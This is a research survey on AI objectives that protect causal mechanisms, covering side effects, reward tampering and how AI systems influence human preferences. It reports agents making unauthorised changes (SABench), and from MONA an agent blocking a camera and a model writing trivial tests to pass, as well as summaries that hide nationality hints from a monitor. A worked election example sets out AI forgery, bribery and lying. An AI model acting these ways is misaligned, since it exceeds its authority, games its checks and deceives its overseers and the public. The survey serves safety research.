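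| Trap | Request | Unauthorised change | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email | Forwarding one of two matching emails without asking which | 38.8% |
| Overreach | Reply to a customer's email about an outage | Also commenting on a linked internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Wrong target | Reply to the latest request for a packet | Replying to an older or similar-looking email | 7.8% |
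| Knock-on effects | Move a review to 11am | Sending new invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

Task success was a poor guide to whether a model avoided unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 completed 88.1% of the tasks and made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs, while DeepSeek V3.2 completed 87.6% and made such changes in 23.9%. Among all successful runs, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, but this figure is somewhat misleading because ambiguous tasks have no goal to check and automatically count as successes. When those tasks are excluded, the figure is 4.1%.

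Every task contains a trap, so the overall rate is not an estimate for ordinary office work. The rate also depends on how strictly one reads the user's permission, and it halves to 7.6% if only changes visible to outsiders count. Three people who had not worked on the benchmark judged 106 possible changes and reached a clear majority on 78. The majority agreed with SABench on 72 of these and was more lenient on the other six. On the remaining 28, about a quarter of the total, even people did not agree on what the user had authorised.

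The problem of setting the weight also has a parallel in SABench. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named, unauthorised changes fell from 18.3% to 5.2% on a harder set of 115 tasks, but task success also fell, from 95.7% to 79.1%. Asking the model to list its intended changes first reduced task success less, but the drop in unauthorised changes was small enough to be due to chance.

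Training could in principle do better than instructions, but the rewards often leave out side effects. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, examined the programs that check agents' work in two popular benchmarks. Researchers also use these programs to compute training rewards. In one task, an agent has to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. An agent that sends a coworker the same request twice still passes, so training on this check would neither encourage nor discourage the duplicate. When the other benchmark's check ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which an agent had filled in a form correctly but had also filled in a field nobody had mentioned.

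By contrast, both benchmarks caught every harmful omission and wrong value that Abrich planted. The contrast is less striking because Abrich designed the errors after reading the programs' code. The payment loophole was easy to close by also counting the requests. Duplicates are a realistic worry, too, since leading agents in a 2026 study by Li repeated an action in 56–74% of cases where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

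Some developers use penalties in training, but not for disturbing the environment. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes penalties for long answers, badly formatted output and faulty tool calls. An agent could delete the wrong file in a short, correctly formatted call without being penalized. Penalties on tool use also raise the old problem of inaction. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may lead models to avoid tools altogether instead of learning when they help.

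Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, came closest to the older research. They labelled each tool by whether it computes something, reads data, makes a change that can be corrected later, or makes an irreversible change. An agent must ask before using a tool of the last kind. This is the idea behind reachability, except that a person decides in advance what is irreversible. A person can also consider things outside the recorded state. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but Kovalenko and Redchych class it as irreversible because the recipients will have read it.

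Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models on examples of good behaviour with these tools. One model's success rate rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 74% to 83% in an online shop it had never seen. Also training the models against bad actions brought no further improvement. The habit of asking first carried over only partly to the shop, apparently because the models had linked it to the names of particular tools rather than to what the tools did. Kovalenko and Redchych then added the effect labels to the tool descriptions, but this helped only a little.

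A list of permitted changes can fail to detect a skipped process. The counting robot's list would include shredding the ballots and announcing the winner. If the robot skips the count and relies on the town's accurate opinion polls, it still makes only authorised changes and announces the right winner. It would pass SABench because counting only reads the ballots, and SABench ignores read-only actions.

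## Objectives that require causal mechanisms to stay intact

The robot that relies on opinion polls differs from an honest counter in what would have happened if people had voted differently. Mechanism preservation makes that difference part of the objective by penalizing an AI for changing how a protected variable, such as the winner, depends on its direct causes, such as the votes.

### The penalty

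A designer could compute the penalty like this:

1. Choose a set $\mathcal{P}$ of protected variables, and give each variable $X$ a weight $w_X$.
2. Choose a *reference world*, such as the town with officials counting the ballots. Note the direct causes $C_X$ of each protected variable in that world.
3. Take every combination $c$ of values that those causes could have. For each one, work out how likely each value of $X$ is, first in the reference world and then with the AI following its policy $\pi$.
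4. Measure the gap $\delta$ between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.
5. Average the gaps, giving each combination a weight $q_X(c)$ above zero even if it never occurs.
6. Subtract the total from the AI's expected utility:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \lambda \sum_{X \in \mathcal{P}} w_X \sum_{c} q_X(c)\; \delta\Big(P_\pi\big(X \mid do(C_X = c)\big),\; P_{\text{ref}}\big(X \mid do(C_X = c)\big)\Big)$$

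The town with three voters has eight possible sets of votes, and Boris has a majority in four of them. If an AI keeps forged ballots ready in case Boris wins, Ana wins whatever the votes are. The gap is 1 for the four sets where Boris has a majority and 0 for the other four, so the damage, averaged over all eight with equal weight, is 0.5. If the average covered only the votes people actually cast (Ana, Ana and Boris), the damage would be 0.

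The robot that relies on polls also does damage of 0.5. The intervention changes the ballots but not the opinions that the pollsters measured, so the robot's announcement stays the same. An AI that replaces a slow hand count with an equally accurate scanner does no damage, because only the relation between votes and winner has to stay intact.

*Intact* has a similar meaning in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* (2022), which treats a mechanism as a relation that holds under many interventions. In a row of dominoes, whether a domino falls depends on whether the one before it fell. This remains true if someone removes dominoes from the start of the row, but not if someone puts a barrier between the two.

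The reference world is a point of comparison, like the baseline in a side-effect penalty, but it provides rules to compare against instead of a state. The AI also need not be inactive in it. If the counting robot did nothing, nobody would count the ballots, and that is not the mechanism the town wants to keep.

The causal graphs in *Discovering Agents* (2022) suit this kind of objective because they give each variable a second node for its mechanism, so one can intervene on the mechanism as well as the variable. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), the mechanism nodes have a causal model of their own. In such a graph, a clerk who invents the tally acts on the mechanism node for the winner, and the penalty applies to an AI's effects on protected mechanism nodes.

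The formula above formalises the idea to help explain it. Its ingredients come from published work, but nobody seems to have proposed it in this general form. The nearest precedent for the idea is *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), which argues that human preferences are about the causal relations between states of the world as well as the states themselves. The formula subtracts a weighted penalty from a goal, as *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) does. That paper also recommends capping the value of the goal, so that an AI can't justify a large penalty with an even larger gain.

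*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) partly answers the question of which details of a history can affect the value of a result. It suggests that once we know the direct effects of something, its value should not depend on anything else except its causes. Under this condition, the ballots can affect how good it is that Ana is mayor, because they are among the causes of her being mayor, but the colour of the clerk's tie can't. The condition assumes that the causal graph includes every effect that two variables share. It permits people to care about causes but doesn't require it, and Vassend notes that a strict consequentialist would want to exclude causes too.

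### One election under four objectives

Suppose that the first of three voters thinks Ana is the better candidate and the other two prefer Boris. An AI is working on the election and has five options:

- It can make a truthful case for Ana to the second voter, who will change their mind with a probability of 40%.
- It can tell the second voter a lie about Boris, which works 80% of the time.
- It can bribe the second voter, who will then vote for Ana 90% of the time without thinking any better of her.
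- It can forge the tally. Officials notice 1% of the time, and then they count the real ballots.
- It can announce the favourite in the polls, which are always right, without counting anything.

The first objective gives a reward of 1 if Ana wins. The second gives a reward of 1 if the winner is the candidate most voters prefer on election day. The third rewards Ana's victory but penalizes damage to the mechanism by which votes determine the winner, and the fourth also protects the mechanism by which each voter's judgement determines their vote. Let $\lambda = 2$, with a weight of 1 for each protected variable.

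| What the AI does | Ana wins | The majority's favourite wins | Ana wins, and the count follows the votes | Ana wins, and votes also follow judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a truthful case | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Lies about Boris | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bribes the second voter | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Forges the tally | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Announces the polls' favourite | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

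With the first objective, the AI forges the tally. The second objective rules out forgery and usually bribery, but it gives the same score to persuading people truthfully, lying to them and not counting their votes. It could even favour lying. If the polls were right only 90% of the time in close races but always right in one-sided ones, an AI that relied on them would do better by turning everyone against Boris first.

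Under the third objective, the AI no longer gains from forgery. Forgery does damage of 0.99 on the four sets of votes that Boris should win, or 0.495 averaged over all sets, and doubling this cancels the gain. The AI therefore switches to bribery, which doesn't interfere with the count. The fourth objective removes the gain from bribery in the same way. A bribed voter whose own judgement favours Boris votes for Ana 90% of the time, which is damage of 0.45. The AI's best remaining option is to lie to voters, because a deceived voter still votes according to their judgement and officials still count the vote.

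Protecting another mechanism therefore moves the manipulation one step earlier in the causal chain. The designer could next protect the mechanism by which the facts determine what voters hear. Suppose that in the reference world, voters hear that Boris took money only if it is true. The lie makes them hear it either way, so it does damage of 0.5 and its score falls to −0.20. The truthful campaign now scores highest, at 0.40. But this depends on true claims reaching voters in the reference world. If voters there heard nothing about the candidates, a truthful campaign would count as damage too.

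The weight also matters. At $\lambda = 0.3$, forging the tally scores 0.84 under the fourth objective and is again the best option. An upper limit on the goal helps because it lets a designer work out a sufficient weight in advance. Ana's victory is worth at most 1, so a weight of 2 is enough to keep forgery from being the best option.

### Finding out what an AI has a reason to control

To choose what to protect, designers need to know which parts of the world an AI could gain from manipulating. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses *causal influence diagrams* to identify them. These are causal graphs with special nodes for the agent's decision and its utility. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent can observe that variable.

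They distinguish two ideas. A variable has *value of control* if the agent could get more utility by choosing the variable's mechanism as well as its own policy:

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{g^X}],$$

where $g^X$ is a new rule for $X$ that uses the same direct causes. Take an AI that can only campaign truthfully for Ana. It can expect 0.4, but it could expect 1 if it also chose the counting rule, so the count has value of control. Whether the AI can do anything about the count is a separate matter. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if the agent's own decision can affect its utility by way of that variable. Everitt and colleagues proved that a graph allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path of arrows

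$$\text{decision} \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to \text{utility}.$$

In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a system recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, which influence clicks, so the system may gain by making the user more emotional if that makes the clicks easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions has no effect on the reward. However, the model must predict what the original user would have clicked on, not what the user clicks on after weeks of reading the recommended posts.

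Designers can apply this analysis without numerical estimates, such as how strongly posts affect opinions, but they can't use it to determine which of two incentives is stronger. They also need to know the causal graph. Everitt and colleagues add that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams. A clerk who forges a count instead of counting changes such a relationship, and graphs with mechanism nodes are one way to represent that change.

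The path criterion also can't distinguish honest influence from manipulation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a person who decides whether to overrule an AI based on what they observe. The AI can make this less likely by behaving well or by distorting what the person sees. Both routes run through the person's observations, so the criterion indicates an incentive in either case. The paper proposes checking for a direct arrow from the AI to the observations that bypasses its conduct, and asking whether the AI gains from using it. It argues that giving an AI the goal of human welfare will not generally remove this incentive unless the goal includes accurate observation and informed decisions as ends in themselves. If this is right, a designer who cares only about results still has a reason to give the AI a process preference.

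Influence diagrams remain in use for related problems. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows.

### Ignoring some of the paths

Once a designer has found an unwanted path, they can remove it from the AI's calculations. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, designed a method for parts of the world that they call *delicate*. These are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would want a company to define the correct ones in a reward function. The method works as follows:

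1. Divide the state into a delicate part $Z$ and the rest.
2. Choose a default way for the AI to behave.
3. Predict how $Z$ would develop under the default. If a full simulation is impossible, use a rule for how $Z$ normally changes, or assume that it stays as it is.
4. For each action the AI could take, simulate the rest of the world as usual but give $Z$ its predicted default values.
5. Choose the action with the highest reward in this simulation.

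In their simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects the 10 points. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and calculates as if the person will stay in the way. Pushing then appears to achieve nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, and it would have no reason to pull the person out.

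The second test simulated a system recommending ten types of article to ten types of user. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. The drift continued because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They point out that several earlier methods implicitly rely on the same assumption. Experiments also can't measure most path-specific effects beyond a single time step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

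A path-specific objective removes a motive for doing damage, whereas the mechanism penalty applies to the damage itself. Suppose a robot's shortest route to a building site blocks the entrance to a polling station. Blocking the entrance doesn't help the robot reach its goal, so the robot would still take that route under a path-specific objective that ignores effects on the election. A penalty that protected the way judgement determines votes would count against that route, because some people could no longer vote as they wished.

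In the election example, mechanism preservation also allows honest persuasion, whereas treating the second voter's judgement as delicate removes the incentive for it. An AI working for Ana would then calculate as if the voter will prefer Boris whatever it does, so lying and making a truthful case would both score 0. Bribery would still score 0.9, and the designer would have to treat the votes as delicate too to remove that incentive. An AI that ignored all its effects on voters would make a poor campaigner, although this might suit a robot that only counts ballots.

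### Protecting human feedback

AI researchers have worked hardest to protect the mechanism by which people's judgements determine an AI's reward or instructions. An AI that can rewrite its reward function or manipulate the person who gives it feedback may get more reward that way than by doing its task.

One solution to reward tampering is to have the AI judge every future with its present reward function, so that it gains nothing from changing the function later. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses two versions of this agent. The first takes into account that a changed reward function would change its own later behaviour, so it has a reason to protect the function from both accidents and its users. The second plans as if it will keep acting on its present goals even if the function changes, so it has no reason to influence the function. Users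 can correct the second agent more easily, but it won't guard its reward function against accidents.

The same approach works for instructions to shut down. *Human Control* (2023) takes from Taylor the idea of *causal indifference*, in which the AI prepares both for being shut down and for continuing, but disregards its own influence on which will happen. For instance, if the designers fix the probability of shutdown in the AI's calculations at 30%, the AI calculates no gain from hiding a fault from its users, because the figure stays at 30%. *Human Control* describes this as a path-specific objective that blocks the path from the AI's decision to the human's instruction.

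Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested another way of blocking such paths during training. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to spend one step corrupting the evaluation of the next. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be:

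$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r_{\text{immediate}} + r_{\text{approval}}.$$

They proved that an agent trained in this way has an incentive to control its present state and rewards but not later ones.

In one experiment, a simulated agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the episode when it saw a box go in. An agent trained to plan far ahead blocked the camera's view with one of the two boxes, then pushed both into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and did not block the camera.

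In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it wrote tests that were correct but trivial, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate tests that it had not written.

The third experiment tested a mechanism with an intervention similar to the one in the penalty formula. A model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training and MONA both produced summaries that a monitor found acceptable. The researchers then changed the applicants' nationalities and nothing else. The model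 with ordinary training did much worse, because it had learned to hint at nationality by describing the same finances more or less favourably. The change made no difference to the model trained with MONA. Reading the summaries alone would probably not have revealed the hints.

The overseer's forecast must not depend on what actually happens next. When the researchers calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and scoring its decision, the hidden hints returned. MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as misleading the overseer about the present action. An agent trained with MONA also won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. The MONA paper's example is a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. The paper describes the method as unnecessary for the systems of early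 2025 and intended for much more capable ones.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to detect tampering by examining the AI's model of the world. For example, an AI guarding a diamond might predict that the cameras will show it safe in its vault, either because the diamond will be there or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding an explanation of why the model normally predicts a safe diamond, then checking whether the same explanation accounts for each new prediction. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes tampering as "conceptually distinct from the normal mechanism". This approach is close to mechanism preservation, with the advantage that nobody has to draw the causal graph by hand. However, it requires a precise notion of explanation, which ARC was still trying to formalise.

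### Harm compared with what would have happened

Richens and colleagues put causal relations directly into the objective. They start with the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both treatments, 80% of patients survive, but doctors prefer the first because some of the patients killed by the second would have lived without it.

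To capture this, Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action $a$ in context $x$ with outcome $y$ by comparing it with a default action $\bar{a}$, here no treatment:

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}.$$

The first factor is the probability that this same patient would have had outcome $y^*$ under the default. The second is how much better off the patient would have been, or zero if they would have been no better off. Counting survival as 1, the first treatment has an expected harm of 0. The second kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived, so its expected harm is 0.1. The agent then maximises

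$$V = U - \lambda h.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second 0.7.

They applied this to the antipsychotic aripiprazole, using a statistical model fitted to data from randomised trials. A patient counts as harmed if their symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with $\lambda = 100$ the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the dose range, small gains in average benefit came with large increases in harm. A lower dose could remove 90% of the harm while losing only 2% of the average benefit. The experiment used simulated patients, but it shows that this kind of penalty can change a decision a lot with little loss of average benefit.

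Richens and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on context, action and outcome will favour needlessly harmful actions in some changed environment, even if the agent retrains there. For example, penalizing risk also led to lower doses of the drug. But if untreated patients' symptoms became more variable, the same penalty would favour higher doses and more harm, because it applies equally to variation that the drug causes and variation that the drug reduces.

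Counterfactual harm still isn't a process preference. Richens and colleagues measure it by varying the agent's action and comparing the results. When the clerk burns the ballots and announces a tally that happens to be right, nobody is worse off than if officials had counted, so the harm is zero. The mechanism penalty does apply to the clerk, because it varies the votes and compares the rules that turn them into a tally.

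More recent work has extended this definition of harm and found problems with it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to sequences of decisions and more than two possible treatments, and measures the share of people an action harms and how much they lose. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to the AI's internal causal model, which may not match the real world.

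Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that comparing treatments in pairs can lead in a circle. In their example of three treatments for tuberculosis, B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. Some invented numbers show how a circle can arise if one counts the people harmed. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient, and higher scores are better:

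| Treatment | First type | Second type | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Switching from A to B makes one type worse off and two types better off, as does switching from B to C or from C back to A. Sawant and Stensrud recommend defining harm by expected utility instead, which always gives a consistent ranking but can't distinguish between the two treatments with equal survival rates. Comparing every treatment with the same default also gives a consistent ranking, because each treatment gets a single number. Someone then has to justify the default, just as a designer who uses the mechanism penalty has to justify the reference world.

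### Protecting a dependence or protecting a state

The conveyor-belt restaurant that Krakovna and colleagues used to test side-effect penalties also illustrates how preserving a mechanism differs from penalizing side effects. Suppose the designer protects one causal link, from what the cook puts on the belt to what the diner eats. The room also contains a vase. The side-effect penalties in this comparison count changes to dishes and vases, but not changes to the machinery.

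| What the AI does | Penalty from the starting state | Penalty from the inaction baseline | Penalty for changing the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the cook's tuna reach the diner | Yes | No | No |
| Tells the cook that the diner prefers eel, so the cook sends eel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rigs the belt to deliver tuna whatever the cook sends, on a night when the cook sends tuna | Only for the eaten dish | No | Yes |
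| Breaks the vase | Yes | Yes | No |

An objective that protects the dependence lets the diner eat and the cook respond to new information, even though the evening then turns out differently than it would have without the AI. It forbids taking the decision away from the cook, even when the diner gets the same meal. A side-effect penalty could penalize the rigged belt if its state description included the machinery, but it might then penalize a harmless repair about as much.

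Mechanism preservation doesn't protect the vase. Nothing the diner eats depends on the vase, so the AI can break it without penalty. A designer who wants the vase to survive must also add a side-effect penalty or make the vase part of the task. The two kinds of penalty can conflict. If the cook decides to throw the vase away, the penalty for losing the vase gives the AI a reason to intervene, while the penalty for reducing the cook's control over the room gives it a reason not to.

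*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that an AI should preserve and increase people's power to bring about whatever conditions they might want, with a fair balance between people and over time, rather than protect particular states or mechanisms. Designers then don't have to list the mechanisms that matter, and the paper argues that an AI with this objective would also follow norms and accept correction. But a mechanism can matter to people even if it gives each of them very little power. In a town of 10,000 voters who are each equally likely to support Ana or Boris, a single vote decides the election less than 1% of the time. If an AI took over the count and gave everyone a useful household robot in return, each person's power to get what they want might well increase, but an objective that protected the count would still forbid the exchange.

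## Protecting the ways people form preferences and decide together

In the election example, one of the objectives protected the way each voter's judgement determines their vote. But voters' judgements and wishes also have causes, including an AI that talks to people every day. This makes the formation of preferences the hardest process to protect. An AI whose job is to satisfy people's preferences can do so by changing those preferences, which is sometimes easier than changing the world to fit them. A town can check a suspicious tally against the ballots, but someone whose preferences have changed will judge the change by their new preferences, and may well be glad of it. Designers can't forbid all influence, because teaching, advice and ordinary conversation change what people want.

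Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may also have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because she is more satisfied when reassured than when nagged. She would then end up truly happy with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

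### A reward function that the AI can change

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process so that the AI's actions can change the person as well as the world. Besides the state $s$, their model has a *cognitive state* $\theta$, which covers everything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's action $a$ affects what comes next in both respects:

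$$P(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a).$$

In their main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and not showing them turns him back. Each version of Bob has views about every step, including steps at which he is the other version:

| | Rating by the usual Bob | Rating by the conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| The AI shows no conspiracy theories | 10 | −100 |
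| The AI shows conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose that the AI maximises *real-time reward*, which means adding up how Bob rates each step at the time. Over $n$ steps, leaving him alone earns $10n$. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout costs 100 at the first step, when he is still his usual self, and earns 100 at every step after that. It is the better policy when

$$-100 + 100(n-1) > 10n,$$

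which is true from the third step onwards. Over ten steps it wins by 800 to 100. Carroll and colleagues proved a related result for changes that are irreversible. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change, because the initial cost shrinks to nothing by comparison.

Shortening a system's planning horizon does not reliably solve the problem. A recommender system that optimizes only for the next click is rewarded for showing clickbait, which gets clicks immediately but reduces the user's trust later. A system with a longer horizon would account for that loss, and this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

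### Eight objectives and two more people

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, which differ in whose ratings count. These are the scores for Bob over three steps, starting from his usual self:

| Objective | Ratings that count | AI never shows conspiracy theories | AI always shows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |
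| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Natural shifts | Those Bob would have had at each step without the AI | 30 | −300 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, but the AI may not alter how his preferences develop | 30 | Forbidden |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, for the next step only | 10 at the first step | −100 at the first step |
| Privileged reward | Those of whichever Bob the designer trusts | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 |
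| ParetoUD | Those of every possible Bob | Allowed | Forbidden |

In the last objective, "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that every version of the person rate a policy at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. The usual Bob rejects any exposure to conspiracy theories, so the AI does nothing.

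An AI that maximizes either real-time or final reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and with final reward a single step is enough. Initial reward seems to protect him only because he started out as his usual self. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts, it will keep him that way and push him back if he drifts out of it. Measuring his preferences again later may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same.

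The example of Derek, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a problem for more of the listed objectives. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he won't pursue it unless his AI encourages him. Under initial reward, natural shifts and myopic reward, the AI encourages him even though he will hate being a poet once he is one. Natural shifts is close to a path-specific objective, so designing an objective to ignore the AI's effect on preferences does not prevent the AI from affecting them.

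Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid clearly bad influence in both cases, and in most of the examples they do so by leaving inaction as the only choice. This is too cautious for Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energised she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Anyone who thinks the AI should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana therefore can't get both results from a single rule that looks only at the ratings.

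Some people might object that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is really so bad for Bob, his usual self should have rated it far below −100, and lower still when he has many years ahead of him. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings, and the two would keep making their ratings more extreme forever. They also point out that adding up the ratings assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Bob, which philosophers dispute.

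Current training methods resemble some of these objectives, though Carroll and colleagues stress that the match is only approximate. Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time come close to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers resembles final reward, because raters judge each answer after it has affected them. This would help explain why such chatbots flatter their users.

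The ratings, then, don't capture what distinguishes Diana from Bob, which may plausibly be how each of them changed. Diana got up and found that she liked it, while Bob came to believe things that are false. Nora Ammann calls the general question the problem of legitimate value change, and philosophers have not settled it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a richer model could let people rate the move from one cognitive state to another, not only what the AI does in each. Such a rating would be a process preference about oneself. For example, someone might welcome losing their faith after years of reading but resent losing it because of a news feed.

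### Limits on how an AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will influence preferences and ask how to govern the influence. They start from three claims, for which they cite a large body of psychology and economics. Preferences come in layers, from passing urges to lasting values. They change over time. And people construct them through interaction, including interaction with whoever is asking about them. The AI should then maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, within five limits:

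1. *Inner coherence.* It should not set someone's layers of preference against each other too much, as when longer hours to support a family leave no time for the family.
2. *Reflective endorsement.* The person should not regret the course of events when looking back from the end.
3. *Bounded influence.* Preferences should not move too far from where they would have been under some baseline.
4. *Epistemic integrity.* Factual errors in the beliefs behind someone's preferences should not be expected to grow.
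5. *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less sure the AI is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

This proposal handles the hard cases better than the eight objectives do. Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his own conversion, so the second limit alone would allow it, but the fourth would prohibit it. Derek's regret rules out pushing him into poetry. A few nudges for Diana would probably satisfy all five limits. The proposal distinguishes her case from Bob's because it tracks beliefs separately from preferences.

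It still says little about how a belief arose. An assistant that flattered Bob into accepting true claims about vaccines would satisfy epistemic integrity, because that limit counts errors and not the means of removing them. The formula for bounded influence has a different problem. If $\Delta(t)$ is the distance between someone's preferences at time $t$ and their preferences under the baseline, the policy must satisfy

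$$\sum_t \Delta(t) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every step.}$$

Suppose a lesson permanently raises a pupil's interest in chemistry by 0.1 on some scale, while an advertisement raises a craving by 0.4 for one week. Over 50 weeks, the lesson uses 5 points of the budget $B$ and the advertisement uses 0.4. Lasting education therefore counts as far more influence than brief manipulation. The second condition might rule out the advertisement, though not in the way Kanwal and Tran intend. They describe it as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap, whether the gap opened overnight or over a year.

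Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline in education could be a human tutor, which would remove most of the chemistry problem. But someone would then have to decide that a tutor's influence is acceptable, as they acknowledge. They also say that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for people whose preferences already result from addiction or discrimination. They have not tested the proposal, and they leave the distance measure and the size of every limit for later work.

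### A change of mind or a lapse of attention

All these proposals assume that someone can tell when a person's preferences have changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how stable moral preferences are over up to two weeks. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Every session had 60 such pairs, six of which came up twice. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

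When participants saw the same pair of patients repeatedly, they departed from their own most common answer about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Keswani and colleagues see the link with difficulty as evidence that the changes are more than random noise, but this evidence is weak because noise also changes answers most often when the options are close. Someone with fixed preferences who chooses the patient they slightly prefer only 80% of the time would also depart from their most common answer 20% of the time.

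A second result is more persuasive. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, and found that two sessions' models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Constant noise would not have this effect. The correlation was small, at −0.12, but some people changed much more than others:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted model | Participants | What changed over the sessions |
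|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied on fewer facts |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They relied on fewer facts, after starting with more |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Very little, and they used many facts throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They kept changing how much each fact mattered |

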